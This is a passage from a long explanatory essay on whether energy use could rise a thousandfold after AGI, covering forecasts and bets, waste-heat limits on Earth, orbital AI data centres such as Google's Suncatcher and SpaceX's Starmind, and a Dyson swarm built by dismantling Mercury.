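Kokotajlo didn't take the bet. He expected no unusual growth in energy use before AGI, so his forecast for 2027 was the same as the reader's. He also pointed out that money would be worth much less to him after AGI, which makes it hard to design a bet he would gain from even if he was right. A loan would suit him better, because he doesn't expect to have to repay it.

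His reply is consistent, but it makes the forecast hard to check in advance. Ordinary energy statistics in 2027 or 2028 would fit his scenario as well as Erdil's. According to Habryka's page, Kokotajlo and Erdil later agreed over dinner on a test based on AI rather than energy. The test was whether AI assistants could replace the engineers Kokotajlo would need to build and run most of his ideas for experiments. Kokotajlo thought this would probably happen within four years, and Erdil thought it probably wouldn't within fifteen.

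All three have since changed their forecasts for AI, or at least reviewed them:

- Kokotajlo still gave 2027 as his median about a year after the debate. It then moved somewhat later before he and his co-authors published the scenario *AI 2027*, according to one of them, Eli Lifland, in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview.
- Cotra's forecast became much shorter, mainly because AI had improved almost twice as fast as she expected on programming tasks that take people a few hours. She put herself close to a reviewer whose own estimate was midway between hers and Kokotajlo's of 2023, or about seven years. In a later interview with Rob Wiblin, she saw a meaningful chance of as much change in the next 23 years as in the past 10,000.
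- Erdil cut his 40 years for the jobs to 30. *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, from April 2025, puts his median for US growth above 5% at about 2055 to 2060.

Erdil had also expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in about five years, and individual AI companies to earn about $30 billion a year in about ten. The same reviewer, writing around the start of 2025, expected the first in about two years and the second in about three. Erdil's forecasts were clearly too slow on both. He shortened his forecast by less than these errors might suggest, because AI's ability to stay coherent over long tasks had improved only about as fast as he expected.

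These revisions bring the three closer together on AI but include no new dates for energy. Faster progress in mathematics or programming is only indirect evidence of how fast machines could build power stations.

### Forecasts on Metaculus

Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, has asked several questions about energy use. One is *Five years after AGI, what will be humanity’s energy consumption?* (2024). Another, *In what year will world energy consumption first exceed 130%*, is about the first year in which energy use is at least 30% above every earlier year. The threshold in *When will humanity use more than one millionth of the sun's energy* is 380 million TW, more than 2,000 times the sunlight that reaches the Earth, so most of that energy would have to be used in space.

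| Question | Date of forecast | Forecasters | Median | Middle half of the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 30% rise in energy use | December 2024 | 39 | 2082 | 2040 to 2196 |
| First 30% rise in energy use | November 2025 | 40 | 2073 | 2038 to 2175 |
| Energy use five years after AGI | February 2025 | 19 | 425,000 TWh | 232,000 to 1.65 million TWh |
| Energy use five years after AGI | November 2025 | 28 | 422,000 TWh | – |
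| A millionth of the Sun's output | January 2025 | 62 | 2272 | 2097 to 3721 |
| A millionth of the Sun's output | within weeks of that | 63 | 2314 | 2103 to 4319 |

The median of 422,000 TWh is only 2.3 to 2.5 times today's energy use, depending on the total used for today, but it is still well above the trend. If energy use grew by 2% a year until AGI arrived in 2030, it would then have to grow by 16 to 18% a year to reach the median by 2035.

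Kokotajlo gave roughly even odds to a thousandfold rise in energy use within about four years of AGI. Metaculus forecasters were far closer to Erdil. In February 2025 they gave a 0.4% chance that energy use would exceed 100 million TWh five years after AGI, a level only about 600 times today's.

Metaculus' *In which year will the world's real GDP first exceed 130%* (2020) has a median forecast of January 2055 from 114 forecasters, 18 years before the median for a 30% rise in energy use. The two forecasts are fairly consistent if efficiency keeps improving. If output rises by 30% and energy per unit of output falls by 2%, energy use rises by 27%, just under the 30% threshold. But different people answered the two questions, so the gap may not be meaningful.

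All these numbers deserve little weight. The median forecast for reaching a millionth of the Sun's output differs by 42 years between two copies of the question dated within a few weeks of each other, although the second had only one more forecaster. On the question about energy after AGI, nobody had left a comment to explain a forecast. Forecasters also have little personal stake in being right about 2272, since they can't expect to be rewarded or embarrassed by the result.

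Growth in energy use isn't certain even without a heat limit. On his blog Do the Math, the physicist Tom Murphy combines United Nations population projections with the simplifying assumption that energy use per person stays constant in each region. World energy use then peaks in 2061 at 20.5 TW, hardly more than today. Murphy doesn't claim the projection is accurate, but it shows that any large rise would have to come mostly from each person, or each machine, using more energy.

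### How much a thousandfold rise would warm the Earth

Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. A car's motion becomes heat in its brakes and tyres, and a computer turns its electricity into heat as it runs. The planet can get rid of this heat only by radiating it into space.

A thousandfold rise in energy use, to 20,000 TW, would release an average of 39 watts of heat per square metre across the Earth's 510 million square kilometres of surface. The Earth absorbs an average of about 240 watts per square metre from the Sun and radiates the same amount, so the rise would increase the heat it must radiate by 16%.

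By the Stefan–Boltzmann law, the heat a body radiates is proportional to the fourth power of its absolute temperature, measured in kelvins (K). The temperature therefore has to rise by a much smaller percentage than the heat. If nothing else about the atmosphere changes,

warming = 288 × ((1 + q / 240)^(1/4) − 1)

where 288 K (15 °C) is the present average surface temperature and q is the added heat in watts per square metre. With q at 39, the surface warms by 11 °C.

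Feedbacks would add to this warming, because warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps heat, and melting ice exposes darker ground and sea, which absorb more sunlight. Climate scientists estimate that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air adds about 4 watts of heating per square metre and, with these feedbacks, eventually warms the surface by about 3 °C. The last column of the table applies the same ratio to waste heat.

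| Energy use | Power | Added heat per square metre | Warming without feedbacks | Warming with feedbacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today's | 20 TW | 0.04 W | 0.01 °C | 0.03 °C |
| Ten times | 200 TW | 0.4 W | 0.1 °C | 0.3 °C |
| A hundred times | 2,000 TW | 3.9 W | 1.2 °C | 3 °C |
| A thousand times | 20,000 TW | 39 W | 11 °C | 29 °C |

The 29 °C estimate is a long extrapolation from small changes, so it shows only that 11 °C is probably too low. Warming of either size would be catastrophic. The oceans wouldn't delay it for long, because 39 watts per square metre would heat their top 70 metres by about 6 °C in a year.

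Waste heat is negligible today, but it would become a serious problem at about a hundred times today's energy use, when it would warm the Earth as much as doubling atmospheric carbon dioxide. Energy use would reach that level in 48 years if it grew by 10% a year, in 18 years at 30%, and in less than seven if it doubled every year. An industrial explosion on Earth would face this problem about three doublings before energy use had risen a thousandfold.

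People could compensate by reflecting more sunlight. The Earth now reflects about 30% of the light that reaches it, and raising that to about 41% would offset 39 watts per square metre. But the planet would absorb a sixth less sunlight, which would harm crops and reduce the output of solar panels. At a hundred times today's energy use, reflectivity would need to rise by only about one percentage point. This approach could therefore raise the limit by a few doublings but not remove it.

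### Solar power, fusion and the size of the planet

So far all the energy has counted as new heat. That is right for fusion, nuclear fission and fossil fuels, which release energy that would otherwise have stayed in atoms or underground. Solar panels use sunlight that would mostly have warmed the ground anyway, so they add heat only to the extent that they are darker than the ground they cover.

Solar panels can add less heat to the Earth than fusion plants supplying the same electricity, because the ground beneath them would have absorbed much of the sunlight anyway. Suppose a panel receives 200 watts of sunlight per square metre, delivers 40 watts of electricity, as Binder's film does, and reflects 10% of the light. The panel and the machines it powers then produce 180 watts of heat. Farmland that reflects 20% would have absorbed 160 watts, so the panel adds 20 watts. In a bright desert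 that reflects 35%, it adds 50 watts. A fusion plant that turned 40% of its heat into electricity would release 100 watts of heat for the same 40 watts of electricity, so solar power adds between a fifth and a half as much heat in these two places. On dark ground or water, it could add none.

However, Earth is too small for solar power to raise energy use a thousandfold. Of the 170,000 TW of sunlight that reaches the planet, only about half gets through the air and clouds to the surface. Land makes up 29% of the surface, and panels like Binder's deliver a fifth of the energy they receive. Covering all land with these panels would therefore supply about 5,000 TW, or 250 times today's energy use. Even on the more optimistic assumptions behind Binder's 6,000 TW, panels would have to cover the entire planet, including the oceans, to supply the 20,000 TW needed for a thousandfold rise.

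An all-electric economy could provide today's services with as little as a third of the energy. At that ratio, a thousand times today's services would take about 7,000 TW of electricity, still more than solar panels on every square metre of land would supply.

An Earth-based civilization that wanted to go further would need nuclear fusion, because fossil fuels and fission fuel wouldn't last. Nachtrieb and Smith estimate that the world's coal, oil, gas and uranium, including deposits not yet profitable to extract, hold about 644,000 EJ. That is roughly a thousand years of energy at the present rate of use, or one year at a thousand times that rate. Deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen that fusion plants could burn, is found in seawater and holds about 24 million times as much energy. It would last 25 million years at the thousandfold rate, but fusion produces the most heat.

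### Growth at 3% and 15% a year

Nachtrieb and Smith calculate how soon steady growth would reach such limits. They use two rates: 3% a year, about the recent growth rate of world electricity use, and 15%, the recent growth rate of AI's share of it. Their heat limit is the point at which waste heat brings the Earth's surface to the boiling point of water. It follows from the Stefan–Boltzmann law:

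D = P × ((T2 / T0)^4 − 1)

D is human energy use, P is the 121,000 TW of sunlight that the Earth absorbs, T2 is 373 K (100 °C), and T0 is the starting temperature. With T0 at today's 288 K, D is 220,000 TW, or 11,000 times present use. The equations could also imply a T0 of 255 K, the temperature at which a planet without an atmosphere would radiate as much energy as it absorbs from sunlight. That nearly doubles the limit, but delays reaching it by only 23 years at 3% growth and less than five at 15%.

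The table applies their formulas for continuous growth to these limits, and to the lower levels at which heat would already be a problem.

| Limit | Multiple of today's use | Years at 3% | Years at 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waste heat matches a doubling of carbon dioxide | 100 | 154 | 31 |
| Thousandfold rise | 1,000 | 230 | 46 |
| All sunlight reaching the Earth | 8,600 | 302 | 60 |
| Surface reaches 100 °C | 11,000 | 310 | 62 |
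| Fusion has used up all deuterium in the sea | – | 681 | 147 |

Heat would stop growth on Earth long before fuel ran out. At 3% annual growth, the surface would boil more than 350 years before the deuterium was used up. Nachtrieb and Smith use boiling as their threshold, which is very late, since people would be in serious trouble at a hundredth of the energy use that boils the oceans.

Others have reached similar results. Murphy, in *Exponential Economist Meets Finite Physicist* (2012), calculated that the Earth would reach the boiling point in about 400 years at 2.3% growth, and the formula above gives 409. Amedeo Balbi and Manasvi Lingam, in *Waste Heat and Habitability* (2024), calculated that growth of about 1% a year would make a planet like the Earth uninhabitable within roughly 1,000 years. The results agree because they use the same physics and depend only weakly on the exact limit.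 Doubling the tolerable amount of heat delays the limit by only one doubling time.

The growth rate is much less certain than the physics, because the 15% applies only to AI's small share of electricity use. Nachtrieb and Smith expect AI to use as much electricity as everything else combined by about 2050. But if AI's use grows by 15% a year and the rest by 3%, this happens around 2059. Total electricity use would grow at close to 15% only after that, and electricity is only about a fifth of energy supply. The 46 years to a thousandfold rise would therefore start decades from now, and only if AI's use kept growing at that pace.

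Smith works for Blue Origin, which would profit if industry had to move into space. Nachtrieb is at the MIT Sloan School of Management. Smith's affiliation is a reason to examine the choice of 15% closely, but not to doubt the heat calculation, which anyone can repeat.

The heat limit on Earth doesn't rule out the thousandfold rise in energy use that Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil tried to date, because their question covered energy used anywhere by "humanity or its descendants". Machines in space would have to radiate their own heat, but they wouldn't warm the Earth unless they beamed power down to it.

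## Data centres and solar power in orbit

Computing in orbit is the one off-Earth scenario that companies are already trying to build. They want to put AI chips on satellites, run them on sunlight and send only the results down. The older idea was to beam the power itself to the ground. The Google paper *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues, 2025) traces this idea to a 1941 short story by Isaac Asimov and calls sending the power to Earth a major challenge. Overview Energy is still pursuing it and has signed a deal to beam 1 gigawatt (GW) to data centres for Meta, according to the automated news digest *Orbital Computation · 2026-04-28* (Agentic Phenomenology, 2026).

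### Satellites in orbit and satellites on paper

Google announced Project Suncatcher, its research programme on computing in orbit, on 4 November 2025. Beals (2025), in *Exploring a space-based, scalable AI infrastructure system design*, gives as the main reason that a solar panel in the right orbit can produce up to eight times as much energy as one on the ground. Beals adds that computing in space would save land and water. The paper's example is a cluster of 81 satellites within a one-kilometre radius, 650 km up, linked by lasers. The satellites would follow the line between day and night, where they would be in almost constant sunlight.

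Beals (2026) reported in *Our Project Suncatcher prototype satellite is in orbit* that Google's first prototype launched on 1 October 2026. The satellite is the size of a refrigerator and carries four of Google's AI chips, known as TPUs. WXXI News' *Google launches Project Suncatcher, a step towards AI data centers in space* (2026) reports that the chips can run for only 15 minutes at a time because of the heat. By 30 October, Google had switched on the chips and the AI model on board had written a haiku, according to the Vietnamese news report *Google dùng tên lửa của Blue Origin đưa trung tâm AI* (Kiến Thức, 2026).

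SpaceX's plan is far larger. On 30 January 2026 it asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US communications regulator, for permission to fly up to one million computing satellites. FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX's Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026) quotes the application's description of the system as the "first step towards becoming a Kardashev II-level civilization". In its reply to objectors, *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026), SpaceX gives its reasons as abundant sunlight, cooling by radiation, and faster expansion than on the ground.

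The FCC approved the plan, now called Starmind, on 25 November 2026, with conditions. IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump's FCC Clears Elon Musk's Million-Satellite Plan Despite Concerns Over Collisions* (2026) lists deadlines of one working satellite by November 2033, 100,000 by 2035, 500,000 by 2038 and all of them by 2040. SpaceX had asked to be exempt from deadlines.

In its approval, the FCC accepted SpaceX's debris plan only for satellites below 600 km, and it requires a new filing with a final plan before any go higher. The sample layout SpaceX submitted to the FCC in March puts all 998,240 satellites between 686 and 1,002 km. If the company keeps that layout, it can't yet launch any of them.

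Investors have put money into SpaceX partly because of this idea. In a Brookings Institution commentary, *Orbital data centers’ feasibility gap is a governance risk*, Tokos (2026) notes that the company relied on the idea when it sold shares to the public, despite open questions about cooling. SpaceX also warned investors that the technology is unproven and may never be commercially viable, according to a Reuters report cited in Via Satellite's *Space Is Coming for Silicon* (2026).

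Smaller companies have flown hardware too. The start-up Starcloud launched a satellite with one Nvidia H100 chip in November 2025. A newsletter on longform.social described ten Kepler Communications satellites as the largest computing cluster in orbit in April 2026. Bloomberg's *SpaceX Receives Government Approval to Launch Space Data Centers* (2026) reports that Blue Origin, Jeff Bezos's rocket company, has applied to the FCC for its own system.

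| Company | Launched | Contracted or filed | Announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | One satellite with four chips | Launch on Blue Origin's New Glenn rocket in early 2029 | Two linked satellites in 2027, clusters of 81 later |
| SpaceX | None | Conditional licence for up to one million satellites | First satellites as early as 2028 |
| Starcloud | One satellite with one AI chip | Laser terminals for later satellites | Second satellite in 2027, later ones of 200 kW |
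| Blue Origin | None | Application pending | – |

### The area and mass of one gigawatt

One gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Sunlight above the atmosphere delivers 1,361 watts per square metre. Panels that convert 25% of it produce 340 watts per square metre, so 1 GW takes about 3 square kilometres of panels. Binder's sunny site on the ground yields 40 watts per square metre after losses, so the same average power takes 25 square kilometres.

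The satellites also have to get rid of 1 GW of heat. There is no air or water in space to carry it away, and GAO's *Data Centers in Space* (2026), a briefing from the US Government Accountability Office, warns that this could be a major engineering challenge. A radiator can only glow in the infrared. By the Stefan–Boltzmann law, a flat one that radiates from both sides sheds

heat per square metre = 2 × ε × σ × T^4

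where σ is 5.67 × 10^−8, T is the temperature in kelvins, and ε, a measure of how well the surface radiates, is about 0.9 for a good coating. At 300 K (27 °C) this comes to 827 watts, so 1 GW needs 1.2 square kilometres of radiator. The true area would be somewhat larger, because the radiator also absorbs warmth from the Earth. Running it at 350 K would nearly halve the area, but the chips have to be hotter than the radiator that cools them.

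SpaceX's published design is consistent with this physics. New Atlas' *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation* describes a satellite 70 to 75 metres across, with 110 square metres of two-sided radiator and panels that produce up to 250 kilowatts (kW). The computers use 120 kW, according to Tom's Hardware's *FCC approves Elon Musk’s 1-million-satellite 'Starmind' orbital data center plan*. The radiator would have to run at about 48 °C to shed 120 kW, which is a reasonable temperature, but shedding 250 kW would require 113 °C, which is too hot for ordinary chips.

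The same design suggests that 3 square kilometres of panels may not be enough. SpaceX's satellites would have about twice as much peak solar power as their computers would use, perhaps partly because half of them would pass through the Earth's shadow on every orbit.

Mass is the least certain part. Introl, a data-centre contractor, reports from SpaceX's filing that a million tonnes of satellites a year would add 100 GW of computing, or 10 kg per kilowatt. At that ratio, 1 GW would weigh 10,000 tonnes and take 100 launches of 100 tonnes each. Google's researchers estimate that a current Starlink communications satellite weighs 575 kg and has 28 kW of solar panels, or about 20 kg per kilowatt, without carrying 28 kW of processors. Older satellites weigh much more per kilowatt. SpaceX would therefore have to at least halve the best ratio so far while adding chips and large radiators.

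*Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (2026) proposes saving mass by building a single long satellite whose panels each collect sunlight, compute and radiate heat. Neighbouring processors would sit half a metre apart and communicate over copper wire.

Google's satellites would be separate, so they would need lasers to exchange data. Large AI systems work only if their chips exchange data very quickly, and Agüera y Arcas and colleagues estimate that each link needs about 10 terabits a second. Commercial satellite links carry at most a hundredth of that. Received laser power falls with the square of the distance, so the satellites would fly only 100 to 200 metres from their neighbours. Google has sent 0.8 terabits a second each way across a short gap in the laboratory. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) objects that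 Google's paper gives no detail on how the whole network would be arranged or perform.

### The price at which orbit competes

Google's researchers think launch would stop being the main obstacle at about $200 per kilogram. They compare the cost of launching a kilowatt with the cost of buying one on the ground:

launch cost per kilowatt-year = mass × price per kg / (power × lifetime)

At $200 per kilogram, launch costs for the Starlink satellite, which has a five-year life, come to roughly $800 per kilowatt per year. American data centres pay between $570 and $3,000 a year for a kilowatt of electricity. At $3,600 per kilogram, which the paper uses as the current price, launch alone costs about $14,700 per kilowatt per year. Free Press Journal's *AI Data Centres In Space* gives lower current prices of $1,500 to $2,900 per kilogram. At those prices, launching the 10,000 tonnes needed for 1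 GW would still cost $15 to $29 billion, compared with $2 billion at $200 per kilogram.

The comparison favours orbit because it includes the cost of the launch but not of the panels, radiators and the rest of the satellite, whereas the price of electricity on the ground already covers the power station. The researchers say that theirs is not a full economic analysis. The possible saving is also limited, because equipping a gigawatt of AI computing costs tens of billions of dollars, mostly for chips, which cost as much in space.

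The price of launching a kilogram to orbit is projected to fall to $200 by about 2035. SpaceX's prices have fallen by about 20% with each doubling of the total mass it has launched. At that rate, starting from $1,800 per kilogram and 400 tonnes launched, reaching $200 would take almost ten more doublings, to a total of 370,000 tonnes. That is about 1,800 flights of Starship, SpaceX's new reusable rocket, at 200 tonnes each. If prices fell by 15% per doubling instead, the total would have to reach 4.7 million tonnes.

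This is partly circular, because somebody would have to pay for an enormous number of launches before they became cheap. At 10 kg per kilowatt, 370,000 tonnes is 37 GW of orbital computing. Google's researchers acknowledge that the mass is unlikely to grow that fast without large new constellations.

Their second method avoids the problem by adding up Starship's expected costs. If SpaceX can use each part ten times, a launch would cost it about $60 per kilogram, and the price would stay below $250 per kilogram even with a 75% profit margin. It is still unclear whether SpaceX can reuse the parts that often. The Los Angeles Times' *SpaceX gets approval for 1 million data center satellites* (2026) reports that SpaceX caught a returning Starship with mechanical arms at its Texas launchpad, a day after the booster exploded.

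Elon Musk is more optimistic than Google. Agentic Phenomenology's *Orbital Computation · 2026-04-25* (2026) quotes a memo in which he estimates that space will be the cheapest place for AI computing within two to three years. SpaceX expects to launch its first satellites around the same time.

### Radiation, repair and debris

Radiation looks like the more manageable problem. Google put a TPU in a proton beam and found that its memory began to show irregularities at nearly three times the dose it would receive in five years. The rest of the chip kept working at twenty times the five-year dose. Particles also flip bits, silently producing wrong results about nine times a year per chip in the planned orbit. For a chip that answers one query a second, this is one error in about three million answers, which Google considers probably acceptable. Training is harder, because thousands of chips work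 on one calculation for weeks. Together, 10,000 chips would have about ten silent errors an hour, and Google says the effect on training needs more study.

There is no good way yet to repair data centres in orbit. Technicians replace failed chips on the ground, but in orbit the simplest solution is to launch spares, which adds mass. If 5% of chips failed each year, nearly a quarter would have failed after five years.

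Debris is the strongest objection to SpaceX's plan, because other satellite operators would bear part of the risk. The European Space Agency counted about 15,800 working satellites in November 2026, according to Libnanews' *SpaceX* (2026). A million satellites would be more than 60 times as many. If they moved at random, close approaches would become about 4,000 times as common, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of satellites. In the worst case, known as Kessler syndrome, fragments from one collision cause further collisions until parts of the orbit become unusable.

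SpaceX replies that its satellites would occupy only 0.005% of the volume between 500 and 2,000 km. This isn't very reassuring, because the satellites move through that volume at more than 7 km a second. The company's operating record is better evidence. Orderly shells and constant steering prevent most close approaches, and SpaceX says that only one of its more than 10,000 satellites in orbit is inactive. However, most of those fly lower, where the thin atmosphere pulls a dead satellite down within years. At 1,000 km this takes centuries. If only 1% of the new satellites failed there, they would leave 10,000 uncontrolled objects in orbit.

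Even satellites that don't fail early must be disposed of, and with five-year lives, 200,000 would retire each year. SpaceX has proposed burning up some in the atmosphere and parking others in higher orbits or around the Sun. The FCC postponed its decision on the plan to park satellites and asked for more evidence, according to *Орбита не резиновая* (2026), a Russian news report. SpaceX has also promised to study how so many launches and re-entries would affect the atmosphere.

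### From one gigawatt to today's energy use

The table scales up the calculation, first to Starmind's full size at 120 kW per satellite and then to all the energy people use today.

| | 1 GW | Starmind, 120 GW | Today's energy use, 20 TW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panels | 3 km² | 350 km² | 59,000 km² |
| Radiators | 1.2 km² | 145 km² | 24,000 km² |
| Mass | 10,000 tonnes | 1.2 million tonnes | 200 million tonnes |
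| Launches of 100 tonnes | 100 | 12,000 | 2 million |

Starmind at full size would use more power than all the world's data centres did in 2025. To meet the last deadline, SpaceX would have to add half a million satellites in two years, which would take about eight launches a day. Operators worldwide put just over 4,000 payloads into orbit in 2025, according to Libnanews.

Two million launches would only build the 20 TW system once. With five-year lives, replacing the satellites would take 400,000 launches a year, or one every 79 seconds. The same arithmetic puts a ceiling on any fleet that depends on rockets:

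largest fleet = mass launched per year × lifetime / mass per kilowatt

If SpaceX launched a million tonnes a year, the fleet would stop growing at 500 GW, a fortieth of today's world energy use. To exceed that, SpaceX would need to launch more mass, make the satellites lighter or make them last longer.

Launching satellites also takes energy. A Starship burns roughly 1,000 tonnes of methane to lift 100 tonnes of satellites, which can generate 10 megawatts. The satellites take about two months to generate as much energy as the methane contained, not counting the energy used to make them. Binder's ground-based solar design has a total energy payback time of ten days.

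This is why larger plans use material already in space. The Moon's gravity is so weak that a kilogram needs only 2.8 megajoules to escape it. Since the Moon has no air, an electric catapult could launch the material without a rocket. In principle, a satellite made there would take about eight hours to generate as much energy as its launch used. Lunar soil contains plenty of silicon, aluminium, iron and oxygen, which could be made into panels, frames and radiators. Engadget's *Google signs deal with Blue Origin to send satellite data centers* (2026) mentions that SpaceX's plans may involve such a catapult. Asteroids have even less gravity, but a round trip to most of them takes years.

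The chips could still come from Earth because they weigh little. If 95% of the mass came from the Moon, the number of launches would fall from two million to 100,000, plus those needed to deliver the first mines and factories. But making 190 million tonnes of satellites from lunar soil would need a huge industry. The first factories would have to build most of the others so that they didn't all have to be shipped from Earth. Machines taking a planet apart for a Dyson swarm would have to do the same on a much larger scale.

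### What success in orbit would prove

If companies ran gigawatts of computing in orbit at a profit, that would show that launch can become cheap and that large machines can shed their heat in a vacuum, both of which any larger project in space needs. It would also show that ordinary chips can survive in orbit.

Completing Starmind would not show that industry can reproduce itself, because people and ordinary factories on Earth could make every satellite without AGI or automated mines. The finished system would supply 0.6% of today's energy use. That is more than seven doublings short of 20 TW, 17 short of a thousandfold rise in energy use and 51 short of the Sun's whole output, so readers can learn very little about the project from the phrase about a Kardashev II civilization.

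If orbital data centres failed, that would also be weak evidence against the larger scenarios. They might lose money simply because solar power on the ground is cheaper and there is still plenty of room for it. At 40 watts per square metre, panels covering 500,000 square kilometres, about the area of Spain, could supply all of the 20 TW the world uses today. A fully automated economy would probably use up much of that cheap land before it had a strong reason to move its power supply into space.

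## A Dyson swarm built from Mercury

A complete Dyson swarm would capture the Sun's whole output, equal to humanity's present energy use doubled 44 times. Rockets couldn't launch that much equipment from Earth, so designers look for material closer to where the collectors would orbit. The best-known plan would use automated machines to take the planet Mercury apart in an estimated 31 years.

### Dyson's proposal

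In *Search for Artificial Stellar Sources of Infrared Radiation* (1960), the physicist Freeman Dyson proposed a new way to look for intelligent aliens, by searching the sky for infrared radiation from their industry. If that industry grew by only 1% a year for 3,000 years, it would expand about a trillionfold and need most of its star's light. The energy would end up as heat, so the star would look dark to the eye but glow in the infrared.

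To show that the idea wasn't absurd, Dyson calculated what it would take in our own solar system. Jupiter's mass, spread over a sphere around the Sun at twice the Earth's distance, would form a layer two to three metres thick, enough to live in. Taking Jupiter apart and rearranging it would need 10^37 joules, as much energy as the Sun radiates in 800 years. He added that he wasn't predicting this for humanity.

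Dyson replied to early letters that he had meant a "loose collection or swarm of objects" on independent orbits, and that a solid shell was "mechanically impossible", according to Wright's (2020) review, *Dyson Spheres*. Many people have nevertheless pictured a solid shell.

Wright, an astronomer at Pennsylvania State University, explains why a shell would fail. The gravitational pulls inside a uniform shell cancel out, so gravity wouldn't keep the Sun in the centre, and neither would the pressure of sunlight. A small push could make the shell drift until it hit the Sun. The shell would also buckle under its own weight. The stress in it is roughly G × M × ρ / 2r, where G is the gravitational constant, M the Sun's mass, ρ the shell's density and r its radius. With Dyson's figures this comes to around 200 billion pascals, about a hundred times what strong steel can bear. Separate collectors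 need hardly any strength, because each one falls freely around the Sun as a planet does.

### The energy needed to take Mercury apart

Unlike Dyson, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) of Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute wanted to show in *Eternity in six hours* that a civilization could send probes to every galaxy within reach. This would make the absence of visible aliens more puzzling. Each probe would carry a machine that could copy itself on arrival. If these machines weighed 30 grams each, launching all the probes would take at most six hours of a complete Dyson swarm's output. Because the launch depended on this energy, they also had to show that someone could build the swarm.

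They chose Mercury because it is close to the Sun and the collectors could orbit at the same distance. The energy needed to pull a planet of mass M and radius R completely apart is about

E = 3 × G × M² / (5 × R)

Mercury has a mass of 3.3 × 10^23 kg and a radius of 2,440 km, so taking it apart completely against its own gravity would require 1.8 × 10^30 joules. The first kilogram takes 9 megajoules to remove. Later ones take less because the planet's gravity weakens as it shrinks, and the average is 5.5 megajoules per kilogram.

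At today's power use of 20 TW, humanity would need nearly 3 billion years to supply that much energy. A swarm capturing 1% of the Sun's output would supply it in five and a half days. The plan therefore depends on using energy from the first collectors to build the rest.

### Collectors that pay for more collectors

Armstrong and Sandberg, who credit an unpublished analysis by Robert Bradbury, make five assumptions:

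- Collectors turn a third of the sunlight they catch into useful energy, after all losses, including those from beaming it back to Mercury.
- The work starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury's surface.
- A tenth of the energy lifts material off the planet. The rest goes into refining or is lost.
- Half of Mercury's mass can become collectors. Spread over a sphere at Mercury's distance from the Sun, it would weigh 3.92 kg per square metre, as much as a sheet of iron half a millimetre thick.
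- It takes five years to turn lifted material into a working collector in the right orbit.

They find that dismantling Mercury under these assumptions takes 31 years and 85 days, with most of its mass removed in the last four years.

Sunlight at Mercury's distance delivers about 9,000 watts to each square metre of collector. A third of that is useful, and a tenth of the useful part, 300 watts, goes into lifting material off the planet. At 9 megajoules per kilogram, 300 watts lifts about 1,050 kg in a year. Half of this becomes collectors, enough for 134 square metres at 3.92 kg per square metre. Each square metre of collector therefore powers the lifting of material for a new one in less than three days, but the new one doesn't start operating for five years.

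| Years since the start | Collector area (km²) | Useful power |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 3 GW |
| 10 | 670 | 2 TW |
| 15 | 230,000 | 680 TW |
| 20 | 51 million | 150,000 TW |
| 25 | 8.8 billion | 27 million TW |
| 30 | 1.3 trillion | 3.8 billion TW |
| 35 | 160 trillion | 490 billion TW |

Removing all of Mercury takes 35 years in this direct calculation, or about 32 if none of the lifted material is wasted. Armstrong and Sandberg give their assumptions and graphs but not their equations, so it is unclear why their result differs. The difference is small compared with the other uncertainties.

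When Mercury has been completely dismantled, the working collectors catch only about 0.4% of the Sun's light, and nearly all the material is still being processed in the factories. With a five-year delay, the last collectors start working about 36 years after the project begins using Armstrong and Sandberg's figure, or about 40 years using the direct figure.

### Why the delay matters most

Once the loop is well under way, the growth rate g per year follows from

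g × e^(g × delay) = 134

With a delay of five years, g is 0.98 and the collector area doubles every eight and a half months. The number 134 is proportional to the assumed efficiency, the share of energy used for lifting and the usable share of the material, and inversely proportional to the assumed mass of the collectors. The table shows how many years it takes to remove all of Mercury for different delays and collector masses.

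| Delay | 0.39 kg per m² | 3.9 kg per m² | 39 kg per m² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 7 | 10 | 18 |
| 5 years | 26 | 35 | 55 |
| 10 years | 46 | 62 | 92 |

Increasing the delay from five years to ten adds 27 years, which is more than making the collectors ten times heavier adds. Efficiency matters even less. Halving it adds only about five years in Armstrong and Sandberg's own feedback loop, although they write that the time scales linearly with the available energy.

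They defend the result by arguing that exponential growth completes the project in a few rounds whatever the details. This is true of the energy. But their only support for the five-year figure is that it is much longer than Mercury's 88-day orbit. Those five years have to cover refining, manufacture, transport and steering, none of which anyone has done on Mercury.

The collectors could also be far lighter. Armstrong and Sandberg think the most likely structure is a film about a thousandth of a millimetre thick on a frame of struts. An iron film that thin weighs 8 grams per square metre. If the whole collector weighed 39 grams per square metre, a complete swarm would use about 1% of Mercury, which miners could lift in about 17 years. In a talk, *The far future of intelligent life*, Armstrong said that dismantling planets was the conservative assumption, and that the daring one would be materials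 good enough to make it unnecessary.

### No industry that copies itself

The calculation tracks energy and assumes that mines, launchers, refineries and factories can always keep up. In the second five years, the collector area grows 670-fold, and the equipment would have to grow almost as fast. Even the first square kilometre of panels would power a mine that launches a million tonnes of rock a year.

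Nobody has built an industry that reproduces itself on Earth, let alone in space. Armstrong and Sandberg cite two designs from 1980: NASA's self-replicating lunar factory and the engineer Robert Freitas's self-copying interstellar probe. The probe's copying machinery would have weighed 500 tonnes, and each copy would have taken 500 years, mostly because the probe would have gathered fuel slowly.

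Going from one square kilometre of collectors to a complete sphere takes 55 doublings of their area. If the machinery sets the pace, that would take 55 years at one doubling a year, roughly the rate Binder calculated for automated industry on Earth, or 110 years at one doubling every two years. Factories designed for Mercury might double faster, but they would have to work without air, water or the millions of products that suppliers on Earth provide.

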